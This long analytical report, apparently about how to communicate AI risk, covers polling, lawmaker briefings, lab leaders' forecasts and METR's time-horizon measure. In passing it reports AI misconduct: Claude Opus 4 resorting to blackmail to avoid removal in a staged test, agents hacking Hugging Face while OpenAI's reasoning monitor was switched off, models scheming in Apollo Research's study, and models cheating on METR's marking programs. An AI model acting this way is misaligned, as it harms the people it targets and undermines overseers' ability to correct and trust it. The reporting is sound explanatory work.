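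Support for regulation was high before and after the attack. In March, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The September question was about a specific rule, so the higher figure doesn't show that support grew. Supporters of regulation also disagreed about how strict it should be, with 30% wanting companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety and 47% preferring that they slow down.

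### When a concrete example misleads

A concrete example persuades partly because people can picture it, though they may picture it wrongly. The best-known example is a 2025 Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer at a fictional company.

In May 2025, the BBC, TechCrunch and other outlets ran headlines saying that the model resorts to blackmail when people try to remove it. The articles explained that the company in the test was fictional, but the headlines did not. Someone who saw only a headline could easily believe that the model had threatened a real engineer at Anthropic. They might also assume that it had come up with the idea during ordinary office work, when testers had designed the scenario to see whether it would.

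Dismissing the test because it was staged would be just as misleading. The next month, Anthropic published a follow-up that put 16 models from several companies in similar scenes, and many of the other models also resorted to blackmail. The company said it knew of no such case in real use. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. It behaved worse when it took the scene to be real, which is a reason to worry, but no one can use either figure to estimate how often this would happen in real offices. A speaker can make this clear with a few extra words, such as "in a staged test with invented emails".

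People can also misread a real incident such as the attack on Hugging Face. Engagious summarised it for participants as a model that escaped, hacked others and deceived people. METR's findings, published on 26 August after the last focus group, describe agents trying to find out how a test would be marked. That motive doesn't make the attack any less harmful to Hugging Face, but it is very different from a wish to harm people. MINT Research also notes that OpenAI had software for monitoring its agents' written reasoning, which would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI wasn't running it during the tests. A listener who doesn't know this may conclude that nobody could have stopped the agents.

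At the other extreme, Society Speaks' *The Hugging Face hack* (2026) reposts a blog item about a commentator who feared a "full-blown AI takeover within months". The attack shows that agents will sometimes break into systems without instructions, but not how soon they could take over the internet, which depends on how fast their abilities grow. Amodei's botnet warning makes claims about both, but a real incident supports only the first.

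After hearing about the attack, Engagious's participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests that the new script may have prompted this by openly mentioning science fiction and Hollywood, which gave people a familiar reference point. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who said that people relate to *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

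These films depict different dangers. In *Maximum Overdrive*, trucks and kitchen appliances start killing people after the Earth passes through a comet's tail, and software plays no part. In *The Terminator*, a military computer becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*, is a closer comparison because it turns on the crew when they plan to disconnect it, believing that only it can complete the mission. Someone who has *The Terminator* in mind will watch for robots and hatred, but the agents at Hugging Face had no bodies and no known hostility toward people. Theusch was most worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. A speaker who mentions a film should therefore say which part of it applies.

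### Briefing British lawmakers

Executives' names have proved useful with politicians, a smaller audience that has more time to ask questions. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with British parliamentarians from late 2024 to mid-May 2025. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One in three then publicly supported a campaign statement that acknowledges concern about extinction and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems.

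García Martínez found that if she said AI might cause extinction, lawmakers would ask how, and she lacked the standing to answer convincingly. So she showed them the one-sentence statement of 2023 and its list of signatories. She explained who Hinton and Bengio were, then pointed to Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Some lawmakers remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. They were often surprised that the people building AI had signed too, and she used that surprise to start explaining the danger.

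Some lawmakers objected that chief executives exaggerate to attract investment. She considers that "a fair concern", and would reply that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. Engagious's conservatives heard about three businessmen and had nobody to question, whereas the British lawmakers saw the executives' names alongside those of scientists who had no product to sell, and could raise doubts in a 45-minute meeting. Either difference might explain why the same names worked better in Westminster. Politicians may also give more weight to famous signatures than the public does.

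Many of the people she met had found AI unimpressive, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She writes that real cases of worrying behaviour helped only partly. Her main example was a 2024 study by Apollo Research in which models sometimes schemed against their developers. That was also a staged test, and some people assumed, as films encourage them to, that a system has to be conscious or evil to scheme. She advises explaining beforehand that the system only has to work out that its developer's plan doesn't serve its own goal.

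She was an advocate judging her own work, and lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who don't. She knew that politicians are polite, so she counted public signatures and ignored compliments. ControlAI has since reported similar results on a larger scale. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) covers more than 150 meetings up to February 2026, and another of its reports counts over 110 British lawmakers as supporters. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compared the group with eight other British campaigns and found that only two had recruited parliamentarians as quickly, at about 94 a year. That comparison ends by recommending more funding for ControlAI.

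A signature commits a politician to very little. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills proposed by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law.

### Congress after the summer

US lawmakers had a real attack to respond to. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, called for mandatory independent safety testing, compulsory disclosure of security incidents and federal oversight, according to MF Strategies' *The Impact*. He had something specific to prevent, and each measure addresses a question the attack raised, such as who should check a lab's tests and how soon victims should hear about a break-in.

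The larger set of statements came in September, after Coxon resigned. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and his colleague Don Beyer hoped that "warnings like these" would bring swift regulation. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and testing were in place. The same article describes a forum in Washington that featured both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, where Sanders said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel".

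The researcher seems to have moved Congress more than the Hugging Face attack did, but the attack had already alarmed Washington, and without it senators might have ignored someone who, as Axios points out, had been at Anthropic for only four months. Politicians also had reason to listen to voters, because the midterm elections were two months away. In *A secret AI framework won't work*, Casar told the newsletter Transformer that voters' main question about AI was whether it would "devastate my economic future or my kids' economic future".

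## How the leaders' earlier forecasts turned out

Lab leaders have been making dated forecasts about AI for years. Several of those dates have passed, so voters who ask what AI will do to their economic future can check how often the leaders now warning about AI were right.

The table grades eight forecasts from April 2024 to October 2025. A forecast is *open* if its deadline hasn't passed, and *too vague* if its wording is too unclear to tell whether it came true. Journalists prefer bold claims, and they repeated most of these forecasts widely, so the leaders' full record may be better than this sample.

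| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human", probably within two years | April 2026 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | December 2025 | Too vague |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that is "a sort of mid-level engineer", probably in 2025 | December 2025 | Too vague |
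| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general, disputed for Anthropic's own |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models may reach its third safety level "this year" | December 2025 | Met, as a precaution |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could end half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
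| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |

### The share of code that AI writes

Amodei made the best-known of these forecasts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He didn't say whose code he meant, and whether the forecast came true depends on that.

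He may have meant all code written anywhere, since he was talking about programming in general, and Business Insider understood him that way. On that reading he was far off. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, it estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20–25% of the code in finished products. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but Google's figures support the same conclusion. Google builds its own AI models and has good reason to use them, yet it told investors in October 2025 that AI generated nearly half of its code, so the rest of the industry is unlikely to have been at 90%.

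He may instead have meant code at companies like his own. This reading is more favorable to him but harder to check, because Anthropic and its staff have given different figures. In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to many of its teams. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. The same month Boris Cherny, the head of the company's coding tool Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). But in June Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged, or accepted, into the company's shared files in May. Anthropic would probably have said so if the share had reached 90%, so by this measure the forecast may still not have come true there eight months after the deadline.

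All of these people could be honest, since one may be counting every line that Claude drafts and another only the lines that survive review. But all the figures come from inside the company, and nobody agreed on how to count before the forecast came due.

The share of lines is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and an AI tool adds 900 lines of tests and one-off scripts that she would not have bothered to write. AI writes 90% of the code, but she does the same work as before. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei*, one participant graded the forecast "false in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is the wrong measure. Another replied that counting lines is a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code.

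In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that his forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but called it "a very weak criterion". He said people had wrongly thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. On his scale, AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, and then all of them. Next it does 90% of an engineer's present tasks, such as testing features and writing memos, and then all of those tasks. Only after that would demand for engineers fall by 90%, which he still expects.

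His complaint about being misread is partly fair, because he had told the audience in March 2025 that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure. But he called the criterion weak only after the deadline, when a weak criterion made it easier to count the forecast as met. If he had described the whole scale at the start, the audience would have known that writing 90% of the lines was its lowest step.

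Amodei's twelve-month forecast is too vague to grade because it uses the word "may". The blog Daring Fireball had saved it for a year, expecting to laugh at it. Its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concludes that Amodei "wasn't exactly right", but was wrong only because his remarks were "too facile".

### Half of entry-level office jobs

According to Axios, Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The article paraphrases this forecast, but it quotes him imagining a future in which cancer is cured and "20% of people don't have jobs".

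US unemployment was 4.2% that month. In a labour force of about 170 million, roughly 10 million more people would have to be out of work for the rate to reach 10%. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. The finding is more believable because McCrory had no obvious motive to undermine his chief executive's forecast. But a company that people blame for future job losses also benefits from saying there are none yet.

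McCrory and Amodei were talking about different periods, although Fortune sees a sharp tension between them. McCrory described the present, and the range in Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. His forecast is therefore unresolved, but the earliest date in its range has passed.

The national rate may also be slow to show the effect he describes. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers. If Amodei is right, the losses should start with this group, which is too small to move the national rate much. The gap could also have other causes, such as companies hiring too many young programmers during the pandemic.

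The wording of Amodei's jobs forecast has changed since 2025, which will make it harder to judge. Axios wrote that AI could "wipe out" the jobs. In his January essay Amodei recalled predicting that AI could "displace" them, then wrote of jobs "being disrupted", and in a footnote that AI "will disrupt" them. A bank that gives every junior analyst an AI tool and new duties has disrupted their jobs without cutting any. If unemployment is at 5% in 2030, Amodei could still say that he was right about disruption, even if his critics say that the job losses he predicted didn't happen.

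### Agents and engineers in 2025

In January 2025, Altman wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that the year might bring the first agents that "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Some programmers did hand over their work to AI. Cherny said in January 2026 that he had written no code himself for more than two months. He had submitted 22 changes to his company's software in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude.

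Cherny is not a typical worker, since he runs the product he was describing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has better evidence, from Altman's own company. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices. If agents had barely changed a typical day at OpenAI by the end of 2025, they are unlikely to have materially changed what an insurer or a furniture maker produced that year. Altman seems to have been right about the direction but too early about the date. However, he said only that this "may" happen, and one company with slightly higher output would arguably be enough to fulfil the forecast.

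Zuckerberg's forecast is also hard to judge. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". By the end of that year, there was evidence on both sides. Amodei wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had done better on one of Anthropic's engineering interviews than any human candidate in the company's history. But interview questions are short and self-contained, unlike most engineering work. In METR's tests, the same model failed about half the tasks that take a person about four hours, too many for an engineer to keep the job.

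### Targets that a company grades itself

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had not defined the term in his original post. He had said that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to run AI systems, but OpenAI's later definition leaves this out.

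The evidence shows heavy use and a fair amount of human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human 4–8 hours. Those tasks are shorter than "a few days". Human interns need help too, so this doesn't show that OpenAI missed its target, but the word "automated" somewhat overstates how independently the AI worked. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

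OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a workday to the total. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power by then. The company gives most of these caveats itself and calls its measurements preliminary.

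Anthropic judged its own forecast too, but it had published the threshold in advance. Under its safety rules, a model reaches level 3 when it could help an unskilled person do things with chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise take expertise such as a doctorate in virology. Amodei told the CFR audience in March 2025 that the company's models were getting close and that "we may actually hit that this year". Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level. Anthropic had not established that the model was that dangerous, and nobody knows for certain whether it was, but Amodei was right that the company would need the protections that year.

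### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's biggest forecast is the arrival of "powerful AI", which Amodei calls a country of geniuses. How certain the forecast sounded has varied with the speaker and the audience. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take "much longer" (The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*). The next month he said that 2026 was the earliest date, not necessarily the most likely one, and that he would bet on this decade (PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

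By March 2025 Anthropic sounded much surer. It told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, which had made no such firm prediction. That month Jack Clark told Politico that such systems "will be built" by then, in an interview that Willison quotes. Yet Amodei told the CFR audience that such systems would take two, three or maybe four years, and put his confidence at 70–80%. If no such system exists by the summer of 2027, Anthropic and Clark will have been wrong, but Amodei's forecast could still come true until March 2029.

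Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make the forecast checkable in late 2025. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he reasoned that powerful AI should be able to do three things almost without human help:

- advance AI research at least as fast as people do
- do the remote part of scientific research at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields
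- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

Greenblatt also estimated interim milestones by compressing the timetable of AI 2027, a published scenario. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI should have been completing most engineering tasks that take a good engineer many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks, by September 2026. By December it should have taken over nearly all research engineering. OpenAI's September figures are far short of the September milestone, since people were still stepping in on most successful tasks of 4–8 hours. The milestones are Greenblatt's guess at what Anthropic, not OpenAI, should expect, but Anthropic would have to be very far ahead of OpenAI to be on schedule.

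Musk's deadline for AGI has already passed. In *Smarter Than Elon*, Tangermann quotes him in April 2024 defining AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and expecting it "probably next year, within two years". By April 2026, AI could beat the best people at some tasks, but it still made the basic errors in longer projects that the International AI Safety Report 2026 noted. In November 2026, seven months after his deadline, Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived.

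### How the doubters did

Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 and put the probability at about 6%, though he thinks systems this powerful are more likely than not within ten years. Anthropic gave no probability, so he assumed that "we expect" meant about 50%. If the date passes without powerful AI, the result favours his forecast over Anthropic's by 94 to 50, or about 1.9 to 1. If powerful AI arrives by then, the result favours Anthropic's by 50 to 6, or about 8 to 1. He will probably be right, but he would gain much less credibility from being right than he would lose from being wrong.

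He was too cautious on a narrower question, how soon models could complete long software tasks. One reason he gave for doubting Anthropic was METR's trend, which projected that models would complete 16-hour tasks about half the time by the end of 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated that it had already reached at least 16 hours, roughly nine months early, though METR considers its measurements less reliable for tasks that long.

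The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, says its median expert has also underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. On one hard coding test, the experts' median forecast was a score of 14%, but models reached 33%. In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists' median answer was 2030, and the skilled forecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

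So the lab leaders have reason to complain that outsiders underestimate how fast the models improve. But these panels were wrong about tests, and their errors don't show that Amodei is right about jobs. Many other doubters have no record because they never gave a date. A forecast that human-level AI is "decades away" can't be proved wrong until the 2040s, and it deserves no more credit for that than Musk's "soon" does.

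### Abilities and economic effects

Forecasts about what models can do have been somewhat more accurate than forecasts about the economy. The two that came true, on the research intern and the safety level, were both about abilities. AI's share of Anthropic's code also came close to Amodei's figure, though later than he predicted. Agents had no visible effect on most companies' output in 2025, and the predicted jump in unemployment has not begun.

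Eight forecasts can't establish much, though. Only two of them concern the economy, and one of those has more than three years to run. Musk's forecast was about AI's abilities, and it failed. How narrow a forecast is may matter as much as its subject, because the successful ones covered one kind of work at one company within a year.

Amodei explained the lag to Patel by saying that AI's abilities grow on one fast curve and its use in the economy follows on another. Start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before a large food company does, because the large company has to consult its lawyers, change security permissions and rewrite old software. He pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. This growth shows strong demand for AI, but it doesn't measure how much more customers produce with it.

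Patel called this explanation "cope". He argued that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and a manager can copy one that has already proved itself. Companies hire people all the time, so he suspected that if they don't give the same work to AI, it can't yet do it. He also saw no large increase in new software, which one might expect if programmers had become far more productive.

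If Amodei is right that the job losses are late, the public should still prepare for them. Patel takes the missing effects as a sign that the leaders overrate their models. Lines of code and hours of agent use can't settle the disagreement, because both rise even when nobody gets more useful work done. Anthropic's employees estimated in 2025 that Claude sped them up by only 20–40%, according to Redwood Research, when it was probably writing most of their committed code.

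Greenblatt asked Anthropic for more forecasts, covering the months before powerful AI is due. Anthropic could publish one before it starts training its next model in January. It could predict how many of 100 engineering tasks the model will finish without help. Its embedded evaluators could choose the tasks in advance and announce the score.

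## How to describe a capability trend with numbers

A forecast that Anthropic's next model will finish 60 of 100 engineering tasks would mean little to anyone who had never seen the tasks. METR's *time horizon* is easier to picture because it is measured in hours of a skilled person's work, and even someone who has never written a program knows how long a working day is.

METR's chart of time horizons has an unusually wide audience for the work of a nonprofit with about 30 staff. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors search it for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down, and some people say it is holding up the global stock market. Private philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no money.

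A lab leader could use the same measure to tell the public how fast AI is improving. She would first have to explain what it measures, because "a 16-hour task" is easy to misunderstand.

### How METR builds the measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR starts by timing people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that take from a second to many hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) explains that a task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded at it. If nobody succeeded, METR uses an estimate.

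AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling covers the same distance, so one hour is as far from two as 8 hours is from 16. The curve starts high, because models solve nearly all short tasks, and falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

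In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *H*, the result is one half. METR's March 2026 figure of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is a 50% horizon, and the model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. If *H* is exactly 16, these two figures make *k* about 0.84. The formula then gives the model a 91% chance on a one-hour task and a 32% chance on a 40-hour one.

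### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

The 16 hours are the person's working time. The model may finish in a small fraction of that time.

The people METR times are skilled but new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a contractor without context. An engineer who had worked on the same code for years could be much quicker. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions an estimate that a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time. A 16-hour task might then take the specialist less than two hours.

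The tasks also all involved software engineering or research, as METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss its plot.

Even within software, the test tasks are tidier than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences. A computer marks every task, which leaves out work whose quality people could disagree about. No task requires the model to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks have a tight budget, and few penalize a single mistake, whereas in real work a clerk who emails the payroll file to the wrong person can't take it back. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that real workplace tasks depend on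 one another and that the goal may change halfway through.

On tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, a model fails half the time, so someone has to check all its work unless the failures are easy to spot.

METR has begun to test work that needs more judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. When models designed new AI tests for METR, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

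### Projecting a year ahead

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Lee lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and a shorter *doubling time* makes the line steeper.

The doubling time depends on which years are included. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR (January 2026) calculated 89 days for the period since 2024. Other recent estimates are about four months.

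You can project a horizon by dividing the number of months ahead by the doubling time and doubling the starting figure that many times. With a four-month doubling time, a year contains three doublings, so Mythos Preview's 16 hours become 32, then 64, then 128. A working week has about 40 hours, so 128 hours is a little over three weeks of one person's work. The table gives the result for each doubling time, along with a second starting point from METR's November update.

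| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | From 16 hours | From 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 52 hours (1.3 weeks) | 131 hours (3.3 weeks) |
| 4 months | 8 times | 128 hours (3.2 weeks) | 320 hours (8 weeks) |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 161 hours (4 weeks) | 403 hours (10 weeks) |
| 89 days | 17 times | 275 hours (6.9 weeks) | 686 hours (17 weeks) |

The newer starting point is less certain than it looks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The table's 40-hour figure is based on the assumption that "about a work week" is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are.

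The November figure also allows a rough check of the older projection. OpenAI launched Astra about six months after METR tested Mythos Preview. Starting from 16 hours, Astra should have reached about 29 hours if horizons double every seven months, 45 hours if every four months, and 66 hours if every 89 days. The November figure of a work week is closest to the four-month result. This is only weak support for a four-month doubling time, because METR had changed its tasks in between and the true figure for Mythos Preview may have been well above 16 hours.

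### How reliability changes the sentence

The same calculation gives a much lower figure at 80% success. Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes would become about 25 hours after a year of doubling every four months. So one speaker could say that by March 2027 AI will do tasks that take a person more than three weeks, and another could say about three working days. Both would be using the same model, the same tests and the same growth rate. A listener can't tell what either claim means unless the speaker adds "half the time" or "four times out of five".

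Even an 80% success rate is too low for much paid work. Marcus complains that there is no data at 95% or 99%. The formula gives a rough guess of about half an hour for Mythos Preview's 95% horizon. That guess could easily be wrong, because the formula assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it may exaggerate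 how much the models improved in those years.

### How much to trust the starting figure

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before it, was 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote, in a post that Lee quotes, that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At one doubling every four months, the Mythos Preview interval becomes 68 to 440 hours after a year, or 1.7 to 11 working weeks, so uncertainty about the model's current level affects the forecast at least as much as the choice of doubling time does.

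Cheating makes the figure still harder to interpret. A model cheats on a test if, for example, it finds the answer that the marking program expects and copies it. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. The horizon is shorter if those attempts count as failures than if they count as successes. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

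The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend in several ways to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If METR's times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is wrong but the trend line is just as steep. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

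A speaker can therefore be more confident about "doubling every four months or so" than about "16 hours". But the analysis tested only the human times, and it can't show that the next year will resemble the last one. METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The doubling time could shrink further if that continues, or grow if the labs agree to slow down, as Amodei has asked.

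### Why listeners guess too low

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps doubling *exponential growth bias*, and it persists even when people have all the numbers they need. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. In their experiments it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't improve their answers.

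Word choice can help people understand exponential growth, as the economists Schonger and Sele found during the COVID-19 pandemic in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020). They described a country with 974 cases, where the number grew by 26% a day, which is the same as doubling every three days. After 30 days, the country would have almost a million cases. Protective measures would cut the growth to 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days, and the country would have about 13,000 cases instead.

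Most participants who saw daily percentages drastically underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent. Those who saw doubling times made smaller errors but still guessed too low. People did best when the question was about time. The median participant correctly judged that the measures would delay the millionth case by 50 days.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work by Schonger and Sele that found the bias even in highly educated people who know about it. So a speaker shouldn't expect a warning about the bias to correct it, and should instead do the multiplication herself and give the result.

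The pandemic experiment also suggests how to word a statement about AI. "Horizons grow by 19% a month" is mathematically the same as "horizons double every four months", but listeners would probably underestimate growth more if they heard the first. It may be even better to say when AI will reach a familiar length. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, models need two doublings to reach 160 hours, a working month. They would get there in May 2027 at the four-month pace and in November 2027 at the seven-month pace. A six-month delay is easier to picture than the difference between 320 and 131 hours. This wording is easy to try, though no one has tested whether it works for AI as it did for infections.

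People who know the trend well can also forecast too little growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon at year's end would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of exceeding about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. If the November report of a work week is right, the outcome is near the top of her range. She had started from the long-run doubling time and added only a little for the chance that growth had sped up.

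### From test tasks to real work

An employer can't tell from a projection of test results what AI will do in her office. The best evidence on that comes from the labs, which can compare the results with their own research.

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks by themselves. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. On METR's tests, the best models complete about half of the tasks that take a person a working week. At a success rate of about half, the real research tasks are therefore roughly 10 to 20 times shorter than METR's test tasks.

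Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Both kinds of work are done inside one AI company, and many people would call both programming.

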